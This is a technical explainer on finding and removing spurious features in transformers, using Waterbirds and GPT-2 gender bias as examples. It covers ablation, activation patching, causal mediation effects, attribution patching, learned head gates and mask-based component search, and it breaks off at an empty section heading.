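# Removing spurious features from transformers by intervening on attention heads, the residual stream and MLP neurons

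## Spurious features and the parts of a transformer that can carry them

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the label in a model's training data but does not make the label correct. Photographs of gulls usually include water, so a network can learn to identify gulls by detecting water, and it will then misclassify a gull standing in a ploughed field. The core feature is the property that should determine the label, in this case the bird. Engineers can address the problem by collecting more balanced data or changing the training objective. They can also look for the parts of the network that carry the spurious feature and edit them. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models.

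Ordinary training does not favor the core feature. Gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that two features that lower the error equally well are therefore equally good choices in training.

Image background is the standard example of a spurious feature, and the Waterbirds dataset described below isolates it. In reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, the usual example is response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this to the preference data, where longer answers appear too often among the ones people chose. Length is less clearly spurious than background, because on some prompts people do want the longer answer.

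Gender can play the same role when a model predicts someone's occupation. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Their test set, GenderBias-VL, contains generated pictures of men and women in each of 177 occupations. They calculated the absolute difference between accuracy on men and accuracy on women for each occupation, then averaged these differences. CLIP had learned the association between gender and occupation from the captioned images in its original training, not from training on a skewed occupation task.

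### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds are on land backgrounds. Each combination of bird and background forms a group, and the smallest of the four, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

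Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{y,\,a}\; \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

Here $y$ is the kind of bird, $a$ is the background and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. Average accuracy almost completely hides the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. They weight the average by each group's share of the training data, so if waterbirds on land are the worst group, a 40% error rate there lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

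A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on that weighted average and 0% on the worst group. One of their networks came close after a single pass through the data, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. The fully trained network's 60.0% on the worst group is harder to interpret. That network fitted every group of training images perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and failed only on new images from the rare groups. Its score therefore reflects both a reliance on the background and the difficulty of generalising from very few examples.

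The benchmark also has flaws that affect small differences between methods. The original script identified waterbirds by searching for strings in species names, and *tern* occurs inside *Western*, so it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains. A model that correctly classifies a Western Meadowlark as a landbird is therefore scored as wrong. With whole-word matching, the share of waterbirds in the bird collection falls from about 23% to 21.1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three mislabelled species and gives them as the reason its worst-group accuracy rose when the test should have become harder. Small differences may also reflect sampling error, since only about 650 of the 5,794 test images show waterbirds on land, and an accuracy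 of 60% in that group has a standard error of about two points.

Fel and colleagues built a harsher version in which bird and background agree in all 2,066 training images. The labels then provide no evidence about which of the two to use, and methods that give more weight to exceptions can't work because there are none. After ordinary training on this set, DINOv2, a vision transformer, had 51.6% accuracy on the worst group. It would have scored 0% if it had relied only on background, so it had learned something about the birds.

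Because the images are composites, researchers can also make pairs that differ only in the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps a bird's position, size, appearance and outline fixed and replaces the scene behind it with one of the opposite type, so any change in the model's answer comes from the background. Ordinary photographs can rarely be paired this way, and pairs that differ only in gender or response length are much harder to make. A longer answer, for example, nearly always has different content as well.

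### How a transformer adds up its output

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and square patches of pixels in an image model. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and each of these reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Nothing else alters the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this additive view the basis for taking transformers apart. At any one position, the stream after the last layer $L$ is

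$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{H} a^{l,r} + m^{l}\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding of the token, $a^{l,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP block.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a block. For a fixed input, layer normalisation is close to a linear map with a single rescaling factor, and the terms keep their proportions (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). But an edit that removes a large term will change that factor, and so the size of the remaining terms.

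Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as a unit: stack their results into one long vector, multiply by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting the output matrix into equal blocks, one per head, gives the same result as a sum of separate contributions. The output of a single head at position $t$ is then

$$a^{l,r}_t = W_O^{l,r} \sum_{s} A^{l,r}_{t,s}\, W_V^{l,r}\, x_s$$

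Here $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ at the layer's input. The attention weights $A^{l,r}_{t,s}$ sum to one across all positions $s$ and determine how much each position contributes to the head's output at position $t$. The matrix $W_V^{l,r}$ determines what information the head reads from those positions, and $W_O^{l,r}$, the head's own slice of the output matrix, determines the directions in which it writes the result to the stream. Since each head has its own slice, an experimenter can switch off one head without changing the others in the same layer.

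An MLP block splits up in the same way, into neurons:

$$m^l_t = b^l + \sum_{i} \sigma(k_i \cdot x_t + c_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ contributes one term of this sum. It compares the stream with a fixed input vector $k_i$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds a fixed output vector $v_i$ scaled by the result. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the terms "key" for the input vector, which detects a pattern, and "value" for the output vector, which the neuron writes when the pattern is present. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the block as the same sum over neurons. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use gated blocks with a more complicated activation formula, but each neuron still contributes a fixed vector multiplied by one number.

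Only attention heads can move information between tokens, because their formula sums over positions while the neuron formula involves only $x_t$. CLIP's image encoder takes its output from an extra position, the class token, which starts with no information from the image. In Waterbirds, anything the class token holds about a forest in the corner of the picture must therefore have passed through at least one attention head. Neurons can transform this information at the patch positions before a head moves it, at the class token afterwards, or both. For instance, they can combine "trees" and "no water" into a feature that favours landbirds.

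The residual stream holds the sum of all this. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is about 100 times its number of dimensions. Their output vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues describe how single neurons, too, often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. "The background head" is shorthand for a head whose output varies mostly with the background, and switching it off also removes whatever else it does.

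### Four ways to edit a component

Here $c(x)$ is a component's output on input $x$, $z$ is the residual stream at some layer and position, and $v$ is a unit vector along which the stream varies with the spurious feature. Most edits to a trained model are one of these or a combination of them.

| Edit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $c(x) \rightarrow 0$ |
| Mean ablation | $c(x) \rightarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c(x_j)$ |
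| Activation patching | $c(x) \rightarrow c(x')$ |
| Removal of a direction | $z \rightarrow z - \langle z, v\rangle\, v$ |

The effect of an edit is the change it causes in some measure of the model's output, such as the gap between two classes. Barez and colleagues count zero and mean ablation as forms of activation patching in which the replacement value is a constant. Separate names are more useful here, because constants are used to disable a component, while a value from another input $x'$ is used mainly to find out what the component carries.

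Zero ablation is the simplest of the four methods and can do the most incidental damage. A head's output usually has some average value that later layers depend on, and zeroing the output removes that average along with the information. Mean ablation keeps the average. The choice between the two made no difference in Yeo and colleagues' CLIP experiments, which suggests it may not matter for similar image models, but it could matter where many layers follow the edited head.

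The conclusions we can draw from activation patching depend on the pair of inputs. If $x'$ shows a waterbird on a lake and $x$ shows the same bird in a forest, a head whose transplanted output flips the answer carries information about the background. If the bird also differs between the two pictures, the same flip is much weaker evidence of this, because the head may carry information about the bird instead.

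Removing a direction works on the stream itself, whichever components wrote to it. It deletes one coordinate and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone. Fel and colleagues also use a swapped version, which replaces the coordinate with that of another example $\tilde{z}$ and so amounts to activation patching along a single direction:

$$z \rightarrow z - \langle z, v\rangle\, v + \langle \tilde{z}, v\rangle\, v$$

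All of this presupposes a good $v$. A direction that also tracks the bird takes some of the bird with it.

### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a feature if an observer can read the feature from its activations. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the activations, such as whether a background is land or water. A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the output. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that screens résumés. The program may represent an applicant's gender, but its score must stay the same when only the gender changes. Likewise, a bird classifier must give the same label when only the background changes.

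For a linear readout, the distinction is exact. Suppose the score is $s(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$ and the feature varies along $v$. The score is independent of the feature if and only if $\langle w, v\rangle = 0$. Then no change in the activations along $v$ affects the score, even if a probe can classify land and water from them without error.

A successful probe shows only that the model encodes a feature. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why it cannot show that the model uses the feature: later layers may never use the information, which may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the feature. Similarly, if removing a feature from one layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may still rely on the feature through a second copy or another route.

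The two notions also give someone editing a model two possible aims. They can make the feature unreadable, which is called linear erasure when the feature only has to be unreadable to linear classifiers, or they can leave the feature in place and cut its influence on the answer. Cutting its influence is enough for Waterbirds, and it is less destructive when the model has other uses for the information, such as captioning the scene. Guaranteeing that no later classifier can recover gender from a set of activations requires making the feature unreadable.

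### A worked example

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its final image vector with text vectors for the candidate captions. The image vector is a linear projection of the residual stream at the class token, so the sum over components carries over to the score. Let $u_{\text{correct}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ be the two text vectors, already passed back through the projection. Up to a positive scale factor that both classes share, the correct-minus-wrong logit is

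$$\langle u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}},\, h_L\rangle$$

and each component contributes its own inner product with $u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$. Yeo and colleagues score individual heads with this difference.

This example uses invented numbers for a waterbird in a forest and assumes that only three contributions matter: one head that responds to the background, one that responds to the bird, and the MLP blocks together. The second column shows the same bird over water, with the background head's contribution reversed.

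| Contribution to waterbird minus landbird | Forest | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Background head | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Bird head | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| MLP blocks | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Total with the background head at its mean of 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The model wrongly classifies the forest picture as "landbird" by a margin of 0.7. Mean ablation of the background head corrects this, with a margin of 0.8. The lake picture stays correct, but its margin drops from 2.3 to 0.8, and the model may now misclassify a blurrier bird that it used to get right partly because of the lake. This edit normally causes some loss on the matched groups. Patching in the background head's output from the lake picture would also correct the forest picture, with a total of +2.3. Because this patch works by giving the model a false background, it is good evidence about the head but a poor repair.

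The mean of 0 assumes a reference set with equal numbers of land and water scenes. In the Waterbirds training set, about 23% of the birds are waterbirds, so under the 95% rule roughly three quarters of the pictures have land behind the bird. The head's mean contribution would then be close to −0.7, and the total for the forest picture would be about +0.1, barely enough to classify it correctly. Mean ablation removes the head's information about the individual image, but the head can still shift the total for every image in the same direction.

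The table also holds the other rows fixed when the first one changes, so it shows only the background head's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the final sum. In an actual run, later layers read what the head writes, so removing it also changes their outputs. The sum ignores this indirect effect. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), which introduced this decomposition for CLIP, acknowledges the omission. In the paper's experiment, replacing the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, only from 77.95% to 76.30% in the largest of three models. This result justifies leaving the MLP blocks out of the final sum, but it does not show how much the attention heads depend on what earlier MLP blocks wrote, because the heads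 still received the original stream.

How much the sum leaves out depends on the case. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out earlier information by writing its negative. Suppose the MLP blocks' −0.2 in the forest picture consists of −0.6 from other sources and +0.4 from neurons that partly cancel the background signal. Once the background head is set to its mean, those neurons have nothing to cancel, so the MLP total falls to −0.6 and the margin is +0.4 instead of the +0.8 that the sum predicted. The sum leaves out little for a head in the last layer, which has only one MLP block after it. Gandelsman and colleagues found CLIP's direct effects concentrated in the last four attention layers, which makes the approximation more reasonable for CLIP than for a model in which an early head starts a long chain of further processing.

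## Finding the components that carry a spurious feature

GPT2-medium is a small language model by current standards, but it has 384 attention heads and nearly 100,000 MLP neurons. Editing the ones that carry a spurious feature requires a way to rank them. The available ranking methods differ in how much compute they need and in what a high score shows. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing compute, for $N$ components and a pair of inputs that differ only in the feature.

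| Ranking | Cost | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the feature | One forward pass per input | The component encodes the feature |
| Direct contribution to the logit | One forward pass per input | The component's own output moves the answer |
| Gradient approximation to patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The component probably moves the answer, by some route |
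| Learned gates | A short training run on a whole data set | The model does better or worse with the component on, given the other gates |
| Activation patching | About $N$ forward passes | The component moves the answer while the rest of the model keeps its original input |
| Greedy search for a set of $S$ components | About $NS$ forward passes | The set moves the answer jointly |

The cost of learned gates hardly depends on $N$, so in a model with few heads they can be more expensive than patching.

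Correlation is the weakest evidence in the table. In Waterbirds, bird and background match 95% of the time, so a neuron that responded only to the kind of bird would still have a correlation of 0.9 with the background if both kinds were equally common. Measuring the correlation separately within each kind of bird avoids this problem, but a high value still shows only that the neuron encodes the background. The method is useful for a first pass over many neurons, and some work on reward models chooses neurons this way.

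The direct contribution is the inner product from the worked example above, and comparing it between classes gives the contrastive scores used for CLIP's heads. This measure misses components that act only through later layers. A language model produces its answer at the last token, so a component at any earlier token has no direct contribution. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared direct with total effects. Counting each token position separately, they found that the median component had no direct effect.

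### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the output through all routes. The terms for its results come from causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease then passes through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a transformer, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and the component is the mediator.

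Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the same input with the spurious feature changed. Let $Y(x, k)$ be the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with the component's output set to $k$, and let $Y(x)$ be the measure in an ordinary run. The four effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= Y(x') - Y(x)\\
\text{Natural direct effect} &= Y(x', c(x)) - Y(x)\\
\text{Natural indirect effect} &= Y(x, c(x')) - Y(x)\\
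\text{Controlled direct effect at } k &= Y(x', k) - Y(x, k)
\end{aligned}$$

The natural direct effect changes the input but holds the component at its original output, so it measures the part of the input's effect that bypasses the component. The natural indirect effect keeps the original input and changes only the component's output, which is activation patching. The controlled direct effect changes the input but holds the component's output at the same value $k$ in both runs. If $k$ is the component's mean output, it measures how much the feature still affects the model's output after mean ablation, which is close to what someone planning an edit wants to know.

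These names conflict with the earlier usage, in which each component has a direct and an indirect effect. Both of those effects are part of the *natural indirect effect*, because both pass through the component.

An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Heads A and B both detect trees, and a later neuron lowers the waterbird margin by 2 if at least one head detects them. For a given waterbird, the margin is −1 in a forest and +1 on a lake.

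| Effect of changing forest to lake, for head A | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | (+1) − (−1) | 2 |
| Natural direct | (−1) − (−1) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | (−1) − (−1) | 0 |
| Controlled direct, A held at "no trees" | (+1) − (−1) | 2 |
| Controlled direct, A held at "trees" | (−1) − (−1) | 0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0 instead of 2, and the missing 2 is the interaction between head A and the rest of the model. Patching A's lake output into the forest run does not change the margin, because B still detects the trees. Patching A's forest output into the lake run lowers the margin from +1 to −1, so how important A appears depends on the direction of the patch. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that, with redundant components, it is possible for each individual patch to flip the output while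 no individual ablation does.

The controlled direct effects also need care, because they depend on the value at which A is held. If A is held at "no trees", the model still relies on the background as much as before, through B. Holding A at "trees" removes this reliance, but only because the margin is −1 on every background, so the model always calls this bird a landbird.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

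An early application to transformers came from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied GPT-2, a family of language models released in 2019. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect here is

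$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The average total effect in GPT2-small was 112.3 over 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. It was 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

In one study of attention heads, the prompts were sentences from Winobias, a test of whether models resolve pronouns by stereotype. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. The intervention changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights. The heads with large effects were mostly in the middle layers. In GPT2-small, patching 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144. The heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3% across model sizes.

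Neurons behaved very differently. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the residual stream, taken from a layer's output at the profession word, rather than a unit in an MLP's hidden layer. About 4% of these neurons were enough to match the full effect, and 57% of that group came from the word embeddings and the first layer. In GPT2-small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. In GPT2-xl, the largest model, the sum was 2.9 and the joint effect was 225.2.

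Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but part of the gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their individual effects follows from the measure. The ratio of two word probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each independently multiply the ratio by 1.5, their individual effects of 0.5 sum to 5, but their joint effect is $1.5^{10} - 1 \approx 57$. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures, but those also use probabilities, which are not linear in the logits.

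The difference in location between heads and neurons is also hard to interpret, because the two experiments changed different words in different sets of sentences. The head experiment changed a pronoun. The neuron experiment changed the profession itself, so that word's embedding necessarily carries the whole change, and high scores in the first layers are expected.

### Gradient approximations to patching

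Patching every component separately soon becomes unaffordable. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and each would need its own forward pass. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

$$\hat{I}(c) = \big\langle c(x') - c(x),\; \nabla_c Y(x) \big\rangle$$

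The gradient $\nabla_c Y(x)$ is the rate at which $Y$ changes for small changes in the component's output. Multiplying it by the actual change in the component's output gives a linear estimate of the resulting change in $Y$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so scoring every component on one pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which this method misses important components. First, if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its inputs hardly affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even when a large change would shift its attention to other tokens. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the layers after that. Second, when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in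 the indirect part can make the estimate many times smaller than the true effect. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend using the scores to shortlist components and then patching the top candidates to confirm their effects.

The errors can be large even for the components that matter most. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Most of the error came from how the layers after the patched component responded. Zhang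 and Wang estimate this error with the next term of the Taylor series, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = c(x') - c(x)$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Comparing this term with the first-order estimate also shows which scores are unreliable.

The correction does not always work. On a name-completion task, it lowered GPT-2's error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 3%. On the same task, the single-step version raised the error of Pythia-410M, another small language model, from 22% to 47%. A common alternative is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this method to score all components of a model at once.

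Exact measurements of a few components can also correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' estimates err in the same direction on a single prompt. They measure a sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to the unchecked estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual-completion task. Average effects are the ones that matter for editing, because an edit applies to every input.

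These tests all used language tasks, such as recalling facts and completing names, and none involved a spurious feature in images. The neglected second-order term grows with the square of the change in activation. Replacing the whole scene behind a bird probably changes activations much more than replacing one word does, so exact checks are especially important for images.

### Learned gates over heads

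Instead of changing components one at a time, an experimenter can attach an adjustable gate to every head and train all the gates together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of head $r$ in layer $l$ by a number $G_{l,r}$ between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{l,r} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,r})$$

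The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on a data set. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid, clipped to keep it finite, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0.

Without this push, a gate may stay open merely because nothing depends on it. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then refit them twice from that starting point, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. A head supports the task if its gate stays open despite the push to close, which is scored by $G^-$. It interferes with the task if its gate stays closed despite the push to open, scored by $1 - G^+$. It is irrelevant if its gate opens and closes with the push, scored by $G^+(1 - G^-)$.

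The method needs only a data set, not matched pairs of inputs, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But the choice of data determines what a head's label means. On the ordinary Waterbirds training set, a head that detects the background would probably count as supporting the task, because the background usually predicts the type of bird. On a set where the background doesn't match the bird, the same head would count as interfering. Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics, but did not test spurious features.

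A variant trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one data set while removing it on another. The test used six simple word tasks, such as producing antonyms, each of which a prompt can specify through either examples or an instruction. The gates were trained to disable one of these formats on five tasks, then tested on the sixth. Accuracy in the disabled format fell to zero or close to it, while the other format usually survived. For singular and plural nouns, however, disabling one of the formats also cut accuracy in the other from 98% to 21%. The same objective could disable a model's reliance on the background while preserving its recognition of the bird, if the two data sets separated background from bird well enough.

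A head's role can also change from one fit of the gates to another. Across ten fits from different random starting points, 84% of heads supported or interfered with a task in at least one fit. Fewer than 2% of heads supported syntax in every fit, compared with 18% to 38% for mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single fit can therefore miss a head that is essential in another fit.

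### Why single-component rankings fail

The best-studied interactions are in GPT2-small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and other heads act as backups.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every head in this model in both directions. The reference prompts used three different names, so there was no repeated name to rule out. Patching one name mover's original output into the reference run raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Removing that output from the original run lowered the difference by only 0.29, ranking the head 12th. Ranking heads by the damage done by removing them would therefore underrate the strongest name mover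 in the model.

They also derived a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\mathrm{interaction}| \;\le\; \|\delta_c\|\; \|\delta_b\|\; \max \|\nabla^2 Y\|$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_b$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor is the curvature of the layers that follow. The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs produce similar activations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain why the effects of heads appeared nearly additive in Vig and colleagues' experiment, which changed only one pronoun. They found that the correlation between head rankings from the two directions of patching was 0.996 on a grammar task where the inputs differed in one word, 0.60 on a gender-bias task, and 0.15 on the name task in GPT2-medium.

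The effect of removing several heads together can be even harder to predict. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main name movers from GPT2-small lowered the margin by only 0.28, out of 2.57. Removing them and their backups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum. If the heads that carry a background feature have backups like these, ablating the highest-ranked head may change very little, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the head did not carry the feature.

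Patching more heads can do less damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the known name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads pushed the output towards the right name while the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong name once the circuit was patched.

Researchers disagree about what the backup heads do. The usual account is self-repair, in which other heads take over after damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose one another in the undamaged model, so removing one exposes the effect of those that were counteracting it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found some heads that became more important when the name movers were removed, but three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the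 name movers were present. On either account, measuring the effect of editing a set of heads requires testing that set as a whole.

### Searching for a set of components

Testing every set of components is impossible, because there are more than $10^{52}$ ways to choose just 38 of GPT2-medium's 384 heads. The simplest shortcut, top-k, takes the components with the largest individual effects and ignores interactions. Greedy search adds one component at a time, testing each remaining one together with those already chosen, which requires far more runs than top-k. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with gradient descent on a mask.

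The mask gives each component $i$ a number $m_i$, and the component's output in the edited run is

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\, h_i'$$

Here $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input, which earlier edits may already have changed, and $h_i'$ is its output on the changed prompt. A value of 1 is a full patch and 0 leaves the component alone. The goal is to find at most $S$ components whose joint patch has the largest effect:

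$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le S$$

For gender bias, $\ell(m)$ is the proportional change in the ratio of anti-stereotypical to stereotypical probability, averaged over the data set, much as in Vig and colleagues' work. Yan and colleagues allow values between 0 and 1 during the search and minimise

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\, m^\top(\mathbf{1} - m)$$

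The first term replaces $\ell$ because $\ell$ is a ratio with no upper limit and can produce very large gradients. Its inverse stays between 0 and 1 whenever $\ell$ is positive, which also makes it easier to choose penalties that work across tasks. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes every component in use. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages partial patches because it is largest at $m_i = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1.

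For each component, the gradient of the two penalties is $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - 2\lambda_2 m_i$. This changes sign at

$$m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\right)$$

The penalties push mask values below this point towards 0 and values above it towards 1. One experiment uses $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, which puts the point at 0.55. Every mask value starts at 0.5, below this point, so a component is removed unless its effect on the metric outweighs the penalties. Both weights start small and increase during training, so the search can try different combinations of components before it settles on one.

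After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects all components with $m_i > 0.5$ and stops once it selects $S$ or fewer. In tests on GPT2-small, removing the $\lambda_1$ term prevented the search from reaching a small set, and removing the $\lambda_2$ term gave worse sets. A mask value near 0.5 describes a half-patched component, so rounding it to a full patch or no patch can change the result substantially.

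On WinoBias, Yan and colleagues patched attention weights after swapping the pronoun. The table gives the score $\ell$ for a budget of 20% of the heads. The times are for a whole search, and the greedy search runs until it has chosen 40% of the heads. A dash marks a search that Yan and colleagues left out because it took too long.

| Model | Heads | Top-k score | Greedy score | Mask score | Top-k minutes | Greedy minutes | Mask minutes |
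|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 144 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 1.5 | 68 | 2.6 |
| GPT2-medium | 384 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.394 | 8.2 | 1,002 | 5.3 |
| GPT2-large | 720 | 0.357 | – | 0.370 | 26 | – | 8.1 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,200 | 0.531 | – | 0.563 | 63 | – | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 0.090 | – | 0.094 | 32 | – | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.358 | – | 1.007 | 27 | – | 5.8 |

The mask came close to greedy search wherever both were available, and in GPT2-medium it was nearly 190 times faster. Its gains over top-k were small in five of the six models, as one would expect if the heads' effects are nearly additive when only a pronoun changes. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where top-k's score on WinoGender, a similar test with 44 sentences, fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the budget rose from 10% to 40% of the heads. Adding heads with good individual scores therefore made the set worse.

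The scores are computed on the same sentences used in the search, so they do not measure how well a set of components transfers to new sentences. The penalty weights come from a grid search, so a new model or task may need several runs. More importantly for editing, the objective rewards the largest shift away from the stereotype, while an unbiased model would give the two continuations equal probability. A high-scoring set is therefore a list of candidates for an edit, and patching it fully may overshoot equal probability.

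The results for neurons show this problem clearly. Yan and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of an MLP block's output, so GPT2-medium has 24,576 of them, a quarter of the number in its MLP hidden layers. On the profession prompts, with up to 2.5% of these neurons patched, top-k scored 62 after 17 hours, and the mask scored 1,312 after about four minutes. With up to 5% patched, the mask scored 68 million. Vig and colleagues measured an effect of only 116 in the same model when they changed the profession word itself.

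A set of neurons cannot carry more of the feature than the whole input does. Yan and colleagues found that about half of all components raise the metric and half lower it. The mask can select neurons that push towards "he" and leave out those that push back, creating a mixture of activations that neither prompt would produce. The measure then multiplies the separate logit contributions. The search has found neurons that strongly affect the answer, but they may not be the ones most responsible for the bias on ordinary prompts.

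### Heads, neurons and the unit of comparison

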